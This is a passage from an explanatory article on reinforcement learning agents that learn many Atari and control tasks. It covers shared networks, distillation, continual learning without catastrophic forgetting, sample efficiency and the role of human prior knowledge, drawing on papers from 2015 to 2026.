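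Making the whole network larger may help too. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues found that gradients conflicted less often in larger versions of the network that estimates action values (*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, 2025). They measured this on nine tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, so the result may not hold for games that have less in common.

### Copying specialists into one network

Distillation avoids much of the problem by first training a separate specialist for each game. A single "student" network then learns to imitate all of them. Policy Distillation and Actor-Mimic, both from 2015, did this with DQN agents.

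Suppose a specialist estimates that three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. Actor-Mimic converts these values into probabilities by raising e to the power of each value and dividing each result by their total, which gives about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The student receives the same screen and learns to produce the same probabilities. Policy Distillation works much the same way.

This makes the student's task easier because its targets always lie between 0 and 1, whatever the scores in the game. The targets also don't change during training, unlike those in Q-learning, because the specialists have finished learning. But someone still has to train a specialist for every game, so distillation doesn't reduce the amount of practice needed. The student may also copy the specialists' mistakes.

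Distral, a method from 2017, trains a separate policy for each task and a shared policy at the same time. Each task's policy learns from reward, and the shared policy learns to imitate all of them. The training also penalises each task's policy for moving too far from the shared one. A useful behaviour learned in one task can therefore spread to the others, while each task's policy can still differ from the shared one where its task requires it.

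### Learning from recorded play

Another approach is to train a large network on recordings of many games. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, introduced in 2022, learned from recordings of DQN agents playing 41 Atari games. Its largest version had about 200 million weights. The network learns to predict the next action from recent screens, actions and rewards, much as a language model predicts the next word.

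The recordings include a lot of bad play, so the network also takes the return into account. Suppose that, from similar screens, a weak player moved left and went on to earn 100 points, while a strong player moved right and earned 900. The network learns to predict "right" when its input includes a return of 900. During play, the system favours high returns and so mostly imitates the stronger play. Luo and colleagues note that this method can select good behaviour from the recordings but can't make up for exploration missing from them.

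Scaled Q-learning, also from 2022, learns action values from recorded play instead of imitating it. This lets it combine a good opening from one recording with a good ending from another, even if no recording contains both. A network with up to 80 million weights learned 40 Atari games to near-human level. It could also do better than the play it learned from, which in one experiment averaged 51% of human performance.

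DeepMind's Gato, from the same year, extended imitation beyond games. One network with about 1.2 billion weights played Atari games, controlled a robot arm and answered questions in text. Specialist agents produced most of the recordings of games and simulated control tasks that it was trained on.

All three systems showed that one network can learn many skills. They learned from recordings, which avoided some of the difficulties of learning through play, because the recordings don't change as the network learns and somebody else has already done the exploring. So they are weaker evidence that one agent can discover how to play many games by itself.

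### Whether one network now matches separate ones

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 learn many tasks through their own play. Nauman and colleagues call theirs BRC, after the title of their paper. It estimates action values, as DQN does, but with three main changes:

- The network is much larger, with normalisation between layers to keep training stable.
- The network assigns probabilities to 101 possible values between −10 and 10 instead of predicting a single number. The rewards in each game are first divided by the highest return seen there so far, so that all the games fit this range.
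- Each game has its own short list of 32 numbers, which the network learns during training and receives with every screen.

Predicting probabilities limits how strongly one game can affect the weights. With a squared error, the gradient grows with the error without limit. When the network predicts probabilities, the gradient at each output is the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, so its size never exceeds 1.

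Nauman and colleagues compared one BRC network trained on 26 Atari games with 26 separate BRC networks, one for each game. Training used only about two hours of play per game. The shared network's mean human-normalised score was 84.9%, compared with 66.7% for the separate networks. The table gives the raw scores for eight of the games.

| Game | Separate networks | One network | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
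| Boxing | −0.1 | 45.1 | 12.1 |
| Krull | 5,278 | 6,765 | 2,666 |
| Road Runner | 11,887 | 18,021 | 7,845 |
| Gopher | 512 | 1,478 | 2,413 |
| Seaquest | 435 | 635 | 42,055 |
| Bank Heist | 960 | 105 | 753 |
| Kangaroo | 3,644 | 1,184 | 3,035 |
| Q*bert | 4,781 | 1,955 | 13,455 |

Boxing accounts for about four-fifths of the shared network's lead in mean score. Without it, the means would be about 73% for the shared network and 69% for the separate ones. The separate networks scored higher in 15 of the 26 games, although one of those results, in Ms. Pac-Man, appears to be a misprint. The shared network's advantage does not come only from Boxing, however, since the scores imply a median of about 45% for it and about a third for the separate networks. Overall, the shared network seems to have done about as well as the separate ones, with large gains in some games and large losses in others.

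Pu and colleagues reached a similar result with ScaleZero, which adds a mixture of experts to UniZero. They used the same 26 games and also allowed about two hours of play in each.

| System | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| UniZero, 26 separate networks | 38% | 21% |
| UniZero, one network | 31% | 16% |
| ScaleZero, one network | 39% | 16% |

ScaleZero matched the separate networks' mean score, but its median score was lower. Pu and colleagues conclude that it performs on par with specialists, which is reasonable for the mean but overstates its performance on a typical game.

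Both comparisons also involve fairly weak specialists, because two hours of play is very little for these methods. They show that sharing a network need not reduce performance much when practice is scarce, but not that one network can match an agent like Agent57, which trained for billions of frames.

More recently, *AtariBench* (2026) compared game-specific agents with general-purpose vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The specialists again did better, coming first in 14 of 16 Atari games. This is a different comparison, though, because the specialists had trained at length on those games.

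### The size and cost of a shared network

Nauman and colleagues used BRC's largest network, which had about a billion weights, for simulated robots rather than Atari. On nine humanoid tasks, separate networks stopped improving with size at around 64 million weights, while a shared network kept improving beyond 250 million. On a harder set of 20 humanoid tasks, the shared network matched the best single-task agents with one-fortieth as many weight updates. Each of its updates can serve all 20 tasks, whereas separate networks each need their own updates.

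A shared network can sometimes be smaller. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) describes a world model with only 16 million weights that learned up to 14 humanoid tasks with relatively little practice. These tasks have more in common than Atari games do. They all use the same kind of simulated body, so much of what the network learns in one is likely to be useful in another.

Another way to reduce the practice needed is to stop training on tasks the network has already learned. Pu and colleagues tested this on 18 simulated control tasks. They froze the weights already trained and added small sets of new weights for the remaining tasks. The network matched the single-task agents with 71.5% of the practice ScaleZero otherwise needed.

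*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) describes Newt, an agent trained on 200 tasks at once, including 27 Atari games, 19 new arcade-style tasks and many robot-control tasks. Newt also receives a written description of each task, such as an instruction to collect coins while avoiding asteroids, because two tasks with the same robot and objects could otherwise look identical.

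Newt first learns from 10 to 40 demonstrations of each task. Hansen and colleagues produced these by training 200 single-task agents, so although the final agent is one network, the total training behind it includes the training of those 200 agents. Hansen and colleagues also gave tasks different discounts, because some tasks last much longer than others.

It is also unclear how much Newt's world model contributes. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the agent MR.Q on the same set of tasks. MR.Q learns to predict what will happen next, which helps it form a useful internal description of the game, but it does not plan with these predictions. After 10 million training steps, it matched or beat Newt in all ten groups of tasks.

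The researchers take this as evidence that good representations matter more than planning. But a simpler agent without the learned representation also matched or beat Newt in all four groups where they tested it. Newt may just learn slowly at first, since earlier tests had allowed 100 million steps. MR.Q did beat the simpler agent in three of those four groups, which is better evidence that MR.Q's predictions helped.

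### Results on games left out of training

To test whether a shared network helps with a new game, researchers choose games that were left out of its training and compare its performance on them with that of a network that starts from random weights.

The Multi-Game Decision Transformer was trained on 41 games, then trained further on a small amount of recorded play from each of five held-out games. It performed better on those games than models trained from scratch on the same recordings. This is evidence of transfer, but it doesn't show that the agent can play a new game without training on it or learn one through its own play.

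Nauman and colleagues came closer to testing how well a network learns games it has not seen. They trained a BRC network on 26 Atari games, then used its weights to initialise separate agents, which practised on 20 other games. They ran similar tests with robots. On average, these agents learned faster than agents that started from random weights. However, an average over 20 games does not show in how many of them the shared weights helped, and the researchers still trained a separate network for each new game.

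For the robot tasks, Nauman and colleagues also tried giving a new agent all the recorded experience from the earlier training instead of the trained weights, but the weights helped more. Larger networks and more training tasks also led to better results on new humanoid tasks. The biggest success was with an agent that had learned to handle 85 objects with a simulated robot hand. With its weights frozen, it handled 29 new objects with a success rate above 90%. It needed only about 300 steps of practice to choose which of the 85 learned task descriptions to reuse. But a new object for the same hand is a much smaller change than a new game. Nauman and colleagues also say their results do not yet explain when tasks help one another.

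MR.Q transferred better than Newt to unseen tasks, both with no practice on them and with a little. Hansen and colleagues also found that Newt could adapt quickly to new tasks with further training. But Newt's developers do not expect it to work reliably on unseen tasks without that training, according to the copy of its documentation on AlphaNeural.

Luo and colleagues report a 2026 experiment with browser games in which a student network with 4 billion weights learned from hand-written programs that played two or three games, then attempted two others, GeoDash and Doodle Jump. It completed the first task in 26 of 30 attempts in GeoDash and 24 of 30 in Doodle Jump, while the best results from other methods were 19 and 12. The second task was too long to finish within the 100 steps allowed, so the researchers compared progress. The student got further than the best alternative in Doodle Jump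 (39.4% against 24.3%) but fell slightly short of it in GeoDash (58.0% against 59.6%).

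## Learning games one after another without forgetting

A network that trains on 57 games at once keeps practising all of them until training ends. People usually learn games in sequence. Someone can play chess for a year, switch to poker for the next, and still play decent chess afterwards. An agent that learns this way trains only on its current game, and it may be unable to store enough old play to keep practising the others. Researchers call this continual learning. It involves three requirements that are easy to confuse:

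- Retention means still playing the old games well after learning new ones.
- Plasticity means still being able to learn, however many games came before.
- Forward transfer means learning a new game faster because of the old ones.

An agent can meet one requirement and fail the others. If it keeps a separate network for every game, it forgets nothing, but learning chess does not help it learn poker. If it resets its weights before learning each new game, it keeps its ability to learn but forgets every earlier game.

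*ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) measures forgetting and transfer separately. A score of 0% represents random play, and 100% is the level the agent reaches when it trains on one game alone. If an agent scores 90% in Boxing at the end of its Boxing training and 20% after training on five more games, its forgetting is 70 percentage points. If it averaged 60% during its Boxing training, while an agent with no earlier games averaged 50%, its forward transfer is (60 − 50) / 50, or +20%. A negative figure would mean that the earlier games had hindered its learning of Boxing.

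### Why a new game erases an old one

When training on game A ends, A's loss is close to a minimum, so small changes to the weights do little harm to performance on A. The harm grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights move. Training on game B can move them a long way, and without data from A, nothing pushes them back. The result is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on something new.

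In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) measured how severe this forgetting is in an agent much like DQN. They trained it on ten Atari games that DQN can play at human level, presenting them in random order and returning to earlier ones. Human-level play in a game earned 1 point, and better play earned no more, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, and the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time.

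DQN's replay memory doesn't prevent forgetting, because it holds only the most recent million steps. After a million steps of a new game, it contains nothing from earlier games. A larger memory would help, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues object that the amount of stored play would have to grow with the number of games.

In 2017, Justesen and colleagues named elastic weight consolidation, progressive neural networks and PathNet as progress on this problem. All three methods came from DeepMind.

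### Elastic weight consolidation

A large network can usually play a game equally well with many different settings of its weights. There may therefore be a good setting for game B close to the one the network found for game A. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, looks for it by adding a penalty to B's loss:

total loss = loss on B + sum over all weights of (λ/2) × F × (new weight − old weight)²

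The old weight is the weight's value when training on A ended. F is the weight's importance for A, and λ (lambda) sets how strongly the method protects A overall. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back toward its old value, and the springs are stiffer for the weights that matter most for A.

Suppose λ is 1, and two weights have importances of 10 and 0.1. Moving the important weight by 0.5 adds a penalty of ½ × 10 × 0.5² = 1.25, and moving the other equally far adds 0.0125. If either move would reduce B's loss by 1, moving the important weight would raise the total loss by 0.25, so training leaves it roughly where it was, while moving the unimportant one would lower the total by 0.9875.

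For F, the method uses the Fisher information, which it can calculate from gradients alone. Near a minimum of A's loss, the Fisher information matches how sharply that loss curves upward when the weight moves. Stiffness needs to differ between weights. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave every weight the same stiffness in a test on images of handwritten digits, the network remembered the first task better but could not learn the second properly.

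On the ten Atari games, the method let one network learn several games and retain them, but its total score was lower than ten separate DQN agents would have achieved. The researchers found a likely reason when they added random noise to weights that the Fisher information rated as irrelevant. The noise should not have affected the score, but it did as much harm as noise spread across weights rated merely unimportant. The method therefore treated some weights as safe to change when they were not.

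The agent also had help from a separate short-term memory for each game, a small set of weights used only for that game, and a component that guessed from the screen which game was running. Telling the agent which game it was playing improved its results only modestly. Because the agent returned to the same games, the experiment does not show how long it would have remembered a game it never saw again.

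Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the image experiments in a paper with the same title as the original. They confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows the learning of new tasks. This slowdown seems hard to avoid, since each finished game constrains more of the weights and leaves fewer free to change.

### Progressive networks

*Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016) avoids forgetting by never changing the weights learned on earlier games. The agent learns its first game with an ordinary network, called a column, and then freezes it. For the next game it adds a new column with random weights. Each layer of the new column after the first receives the output of the previous layer in both columns. The new column can use what the old one detects on the screen, such as moving objects, or learn to ignore it.

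The design therefore prevents forgetting entirely, so the experiments tested transfer. Rusu and colleagues trained columns on Pong, River Raid and Seaquest, then added a column for each of 12 other Atari games. They compared average scores during training with those of a network that learned only the new game. Transfer was positive in 8 of the 12 games and negative in two. Fine-tuning, which continues to train the old network on the new game, gave positive transfer in only five.

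Progressive networks had a small average advantage over fine-tuning. With a network trained from scratch set at 100%, fine-tuning averaged 133%, a progressive network with two columns 132%, and one with four columns 141%. The main benefit of progressive networks is that they keep the old skill, which fine-tuning destroys.

Rusu and colleagues also found that the old columns sometimes did harm. Transfer was worst when the new column relied entirely on the old visual features. They suggest that borrowed features may quickly produce a passable policy that the agent then fails to improve on.

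The network grows quickly as games are added. Every column connects to all the earlier ones, so ten games need 45 sets of connections between columns and 57 games need 1,596. Someone must also specify which game is being played so that the network uses the right column. Each added column used less of its capacity than the one before, which suggests that much of the growth is unnecessary.

Researchers still compare new methods with progressive networks. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method had better average performance and forward transfer than progressive networks on two Atari sequences. Each sequence consisted of modes of a single game, Space Invaders or Freeway, so the tasks had far more in common than Pong and Seaquest do.

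### PathNet

*PathNet* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2017) keeps the network at a fixed size and searches for the parts worth reusing. It uses a network with four layers of ten small modules, and a path through the network uses up to four modules in each layer. The method starts with 64 random paths, and each one plays a few rounds of the game while ordinary reinforcement learning trains its modules. Slightly altered copies of better paths replace those that score badly, until nearly all the paths are the same. The method then freezes the modules on the best path, resets the rest to random weights, and evolves new paths for the next game.

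Fernando and colleagues tested this on pairs of Atari games, using the same three starting games as the progressive networks experiments. The table shows results for some of the games agents learned after River Raid. A score of 1 means the agent did as well over the course of training as one that learned the game from scratch.

| Second game | Fine-tuning | PathNet |
|---|---|---|
| Robotank | 4.75 | 6.86 |
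| James Bond | 2.59 | 2.25 |
| Centipede | 1.36 | 2.15 |
| Alien | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Asterix | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Star Gunner | 0.46 | 0.25 |

Over all 36 pairs, PathNet averaged 1.33 and fine-tuning 1.16. Much of this comes from one pair, Robotank after River Raid, without which the averages would be about 1.17 and 1.05. PathNet was slower than learning from scratch in 11 pairs, and all three starting games made Star Gunner much harder to learn. The comparison also favours PathNet because the researchers reported the best runs from 243 combinations of settings for PathNet and from only 45 for the alternatives.

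PathNet has a fixed size, so it can run out of trainable modules. If two games used entirely different modules, learning both could freeze eight of the ten in each layer, and a third game would have to rely mostly on frozen ones. Experiments with pairs of games can't show how serious this problem is.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network that learns tasks in sequence can gradually stop learning, so preventing forgetting is not enough. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained one network on thousands of tasks in sequence, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, and the researchers tested the network only on the current pair, so forgetting old pairs could not lower its score. The network got up to 88% right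 on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did little better than a network with a single layer, and at some learning rates it did worse.

The same effect appears in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk with PPO while the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse at adapting. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. An agent's own behaviour keeps changing the data it learns from, so it may need plasticity even in a game that never changes.

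In the failing networks, many units had become dormant, producing almost no output, others had become near copies of each other, and the weights had grown large. Some popular training techniques, including dropout and normalisation, made the problem worse.

The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few little-used units during training. It rates each unit by a running average of

size of the unit's output × sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights

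A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 gets a rating of 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3, since the signs of the weights are ignored. The method gives the lowest-rated unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the unit adds nothing to the network's output at first. It then protects the unit from another reset until the unit has had time to become useful. In one experiment, a layer of 512 units had about one reset every 200 updates. With these resets, the networks in the photograph tasks kept learning through 5,000 tasks, and the robot kept adapting.

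Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the paper, has since said the ideas behind this method make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The *Nature* experiments don't show that, because they measured plasticity and not retention. The method may even conflict with retention, because its running average mostly reflects the last hundred or so updates. A unit needed only for chess could therefore look useless during a long spell of poker.

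The remedy has also done less well in a more complex game. *The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) tested continual backpropagation and two similar methods in a version of Agar.io, an online game in which players steer cells that grow by eating. None improved much on standard algorithms. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the game's difficulties go beyond the trade-off between retention and plasticity.

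### Sequences of games in 2025 and 2026

John Carmack, the lead programmer of Doom, founded Keen Technologies to work on general AI and chose Atari games as its testing ground. He argues that an agent should be able to learn a game, spend millions of steps on other tasks, and regain its old level very quickly when it returns to the game. In Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, he reports that current agents instead restart at nearly random play. They relearn the game faster than they first learned it, so they retain some of the skill.

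Alyahya and colleagues found much the same with DreamerV3, the agent that learned more than 150 tasks with one configuration. They trained it on Ms. Pac-Man, Boxing, Crazy Climber, Frostbite, Seaquest and Enduro in turn, and its skill at each game collapsed when training on the next one began. Their agent, ARROW, is DreamerV3 with a different memory of the same size. Half holds the most recent play, and the other half holds a random sample of everything the agent has seen. After equal training on six games, each game makes up about a sixth of the sample.

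This reduced forgetting nearly twentyfold. It also slowed learning, because much of each update went to old games. DreamerV3 reached higher scores in Frostbite and Seaquest while training on them. Reversing the order of the games did not change the overall pattern. An agent called TES-SAC also appeared to forget little, but only because it had barely learned the games.

ARROW's result depends on some knowledge of the games in advance, because their rewards differed so much that the researchers set a scale for each game from earlier single-game runs. The sample also holds less play from each game as the number of games grows. Its 512 stretches of play allow about 85 for each of six games, but would allow only eight or nine for each of 60.

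Whether old games help with new ones seems to depend on how similar they are. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports mostly positive transfer between modes of Freeway and between modes of Space Invaders, but mostly negative transfer in a sequence of different robot tasks. Carmack points out that DeepMind's Gato learned a new game less effectively after training on others than from scratch, and comments, "It is a challenge to just not get worse!" However, Nauman and colleagues measured positive transfer, on average, to new Atari games.

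*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that training on varied tasks helps an agent transfer its skills but makes it harder for the agent to keep learning. If this holds for games in general, it complicates the case for training on many tasks.

Carmack has proposed a benchmark that would test all three requirements together. As outlined in Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, an agent plays a series of eight Atari games three times, with 400,000 frames per game in each round, for a total of 9.6 million frames, or about 44 hours of play. Only scores from the last round count. An agent that forgets, stops learning or gains nothing from earlier games should do worse in that round. An agent must at least beat a fast-learning agent that starts from scratch. It gets no label identifying the game, because Carmack sees no real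 difference between switching games and reaching a new level.

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that Keen's researchers have also built, which plays Atari with a real joystick and a camera. The game keeps running while the agent computes its next action, and researchers can't run a thousand copies of the physical setup. Sutton left Keen in July 2026 to start a lab for AI that learns in real time, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*.

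Google DeepMind also considers the problem unsolved. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, August 2026) explains why the company chose EVE Online for its research. Thousands of players share this space simulation, which has run continuously since 2003, and their alliances, wars and trade keep changing it. The first essential ability the post lists is learning new skills in a changing world without forgetting old ones. Another is memory over periods far longer than current models can hold in context. Agents will start in an offline copy of the game, away from live players, and then move to EVE Frontier, a related game whose rules can change. The post describes a plan and reports no results on continual learning.

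### Whether the weights need to keep learning

One way to avoid the problem altogether may be to save all the old data and train a new network on everything whenever new games arrive. Dohare and colleagues describe this as the most common practice, but for a large language model each retraining can cost millions of dollars. An agent's weights also wouldn't reflect what it had just learned until the next retraining.

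Storing past play is less of an obstacle than learning from it. Carmack thinks an agent could reasonably keep terabytes of past play, enough for a complete record of its history. An agent playing a game soon finds out if it has overestimated a move, because it tries the move and gets a poor result. When it learns only from recordings, it can't make that check, so its errors can compound.

Another way is to keep the weights fixed and let the agent take notes. *Continual Harness* describes agents built on language models that play Pokémon Red and Emerald and improve their own harness as they play. Starting with no knowledge of the games, they eventually needed far fewer button presses than agents with a minimal harness, and closed most of the gap to agents with a harness that experts designed by hand. Writing a new note doesn't overwrite an old one, so this approach avoids catastrophic forgetting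 in its usual form.

Accurate notes can still cause negative transfer if the agent doesn't recognize when they have stopped being true. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) examines agents that save notes and scripts while playing unfamiliar puzzle games. In one game, the direction of the action that brings two markers together is reversed in level 5 and again in level 6. In all three runs, the model Opus 5 carried the old direction into level 5. In one run, it corrected the stored value and then failed again in level 6. In the other two, it rewrote its scripts to make the direction a setting to be tested, and in level 6 it found the right one within a few actions.

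Some skills are also hard to write down. A note can record that a key opens a door, but it can't easily record the timing needed to return a fast ball in Breakout. In a further experiment, the Pokémon researchers went beyond notes and used an agent's play to update the weights of an open-source model while the game continued. The model kept making progress in Pokémon Red.

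## Why people need far less practice than agents

An agent that never forgot a game could still take weeks to learn a new one. DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, which is more than 900 hours of play. The professional tester who set the human scores had practised each game for about two hours. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) estimate that DQN had almost 500 times as much practice, and DQN also replayed each frame about eight times from memory.

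Lake and colleagues examined Frostbite, a game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. Even after 924 hours, DQN scored less than a tenth of what the human tester did. An improved version eventually reached 83% of the tester's score, but it had reached only 46% after 231 hours, 19% after 116 hours and less than 3.5% after two hours. Random play scores about 1.5%. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on video and then beat the tester's average of 4,335 points within 20 minutes.

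That was an informal test on two people, and most players are probably slower. The people Blüml and colleagues recruited averaged 1,373 points in ordinary Frostbite after 10 to 15 minutes of practice. But the improved DQN needed between 116 and 231 hours to reach about that score.

### Learning Atari games in two hours

Researchers now often limit agents to about as much practice as the tester had. The Atari 100k test allows 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. Each action normally lasts four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play, per game. *World Models* (2026), a survey, traces the test to SimPLe, an agent that repeatedly played the real game briefly, learned a world model from what it saw, and practised inside that model.

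Many papers report the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the human-normalised scores, so outliers have little effect. *Simulus* (2025) reports 49% on this measure for DreamerV3, 64% for a world-model agent called DIAMOND, and 99% for its own agent. According to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), the best agent on the test in mid-2025 was a different one, EfficientZero V2, which searches through possible moves before each action.

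An agent can also do well without a world model. In November 2026, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox reported 96% for MeanQ-BBF in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*. MeanQ-BBF trains five large networks and averages their estimates of each action's value. If the networks' errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and averaging cuts the typical error by more than half. One such network alone scored 84%. A single network enlarged to about the size of all five scored only 72%, so the gain did not come from size. MeanQ-BBF took about eight times as much computing as the single network.

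Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observations to Events*, trained world models to predict both the next image and which parts of the screen would change significantly. This improved existing agents by 10% to 45% on several benchmarks, including Atari 100k. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports an overall score of 110.4% with one network for all 26 games, although a few very high scores can raise such a figure.

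An agent with an overall score near 100% can play some games far better than a person and others far worse. *Simulus* gives raw scores that work out to 778% in Boxing and 511% in Breakout, but only 14% in Asterix, 7% in Alien and 6% in Amidar. The 26 games also exclude those that need advanced exploration or memory. The human reference score is modest too. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the average human world record at 123,000% on the same scale, though a few extreme games must account for much of that.

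Still, these agents start each game or set of games with random weights, and the best now roughly match the tester on a typical game in the set. Much of the original 500-fold gap must therefore have come from inefficient use of experience, not from a lack of prior knowledge. The remaining gap is largest in the first few minutes of play and in games where rewards are rare.

### What happens when people can't use what they know

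The leading explanation for that remaining gap is that people already know a lot about a new game before they play it. A player who sees a key and a locked door can guess that the key opens the door, while an agent that starts with random weights has to learn this by trial and error.

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested this by hiding such clues. They built a platform game, similar to Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. The only reward comes at the end. They then made versions that changed the game's appearance or controls but kept the same layout and shortest route. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online and told them to finish quickly using the arrow keys, but did not explain the goal.

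| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects shown as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of the enemy | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Same, and every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
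| Ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| All of this visual knowledge hidden | 20 | 40 |

Rotating the game so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the time to about three minutes. Visual knowledge mattered much more. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key first, but when the key and door were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did.

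The most useful knowledge was also the most general. Plain blocks slowed players by 2.5 minutes, and hiding those blocks among decoys added another 3.4, because players could no longer tell which places were worth visiting. Making every platform look different added 2.9 minutes, because what a player learned about one no longer applied to the rest. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants acquire this knowledge in a similar order. They have a basic notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise particular objects quickly only at around 18 to 24 months. The match is suggestive, though the evidence from players comes from a single game.

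The hardest version was probably more difficult than its result suggests. Many players gave up before the 30-minute limit, and the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25. Several players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

To check whether the altered versions were simply harder to see, the researchers trained a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game with similar changes. The agent received a bonus for exploring, since ordinary methods could not finish the game. Hiding meanings, objects or platforms made no significant difference to the agent. It needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its network applies the same visual filters across the whole screen and so has a built-in assumption about similarity. Visual complexity is therefore unlikely to explain most of the human results, although the researchers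 counted only successful training runs.

On an unaltered version of the smaller game, 40 people needed about 3,000 key presses and just under a minute, while the agent needed about 4 million key presses. With new textures, another 40 people needed 6,500, and the agent still needed about 4 million.

Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal, and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

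### An agent that works out the rules

If prior knowledge explains why people learn fast, an agent with similar knowledge should learn fast too. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes such an agent, called EMPA. It assumes that a game consists of objects that follow rules, and it tries to discover those rules.

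EMPA represents the rules as a short program that specifies how each kind of object moves, what happens when objects of two kinds touch, and what ends the game. With ten kinds of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible programs. EMPA starts by giving them all equal probability, then gives more to those that best predict what it has seen. The calculation splits into separate parts for movement, contacts and endings.

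Suppose a level contains a player and some red, blue and green blocks. EMPA learns and plays it in a repeating cycle:

1. It looks for kinds of object that it hasn't yet seen touch, such as the player and a blue block, and makes that contact its next goal.
2. It plans a route to the blue block and touches it. The block disappears and the player is now carrying it, so EMPA favours rules in which players pick up blue blocks.
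3. It touches a red block and loses. From then on, its plans avoid red blocks wherever possible.
4. It touches the green block, which disappears, and the level ends in a win. EMPA infers that the player wins when no green blocks are left.
5. On the next level, it simulates sequences of actions using the most probable rules and looks for one that wins.

EMPA can learn the effect of touching an object from one contact because it assumes that the same contact always has the same effect and that objects of one kind behave alike. DDQN, the version of DQN that corrects overestimated values, usually touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them.

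A win may be many moves away, so EMPA's planning step would often fail if it searched only for wins. EMPA therefore gives imagined states extra credit for progress toward a subgoal or completing it, such as picking up a needed object. It also ignores states that contain too little new.

### How EMPA compared with people

Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 simple games, made from 27 basic games and their variants. Twenty people played each game, out of 300 in total. Every object appeared as a block of plain colour, so neither people nor agents could use pictures as clues. The researchers measured learning efficiency as

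efficiency = share of levels completed × levels completed per step

A player who completes all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. A player who completes only two in 250,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, about 1,600 times lower.

EMPA was between a tenth and ten times as efficient as people in 79 of the 90 games, and more efficient than people in about two-thirds. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. DDQN took 250,000 steps to finish two levels and never finished the other three. EMPA failed in many games when the researchers replaced its planned exploration with random actions.

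The comparison with DDQN shows how much the right knowledge can help, but it does not test the learning methods on equal terms, and Tsividis and colleagues do not claim that it does. People usually finished these games within 1,000 actions, a point at which a standard deep reinforcement learning agent is still acting at random.

EMPA's designers supplied a great deal by hand:

- EMPA receives a list of objects and their positions, so it does not have to find them on the screen.
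- It writes its rules in a subset of the language in which the games themselves were written.
- It considers only 14 types of contact, such as destroying, teleporting or picking up an object.
- It assumes that a game ends when the number of some kind of object reaches zero.
- Its methods for setting subgoals and searching for plans come from the designers too.

The second item may matter most. EMPA searches a huge number of possible games, but the right one is nearly always among them. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work when the agent's assumptions fit the world less closely. One way to loosen those assumptions is to have a language model write the rules as an ordinary program.

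### Whether the knowledge must be built in

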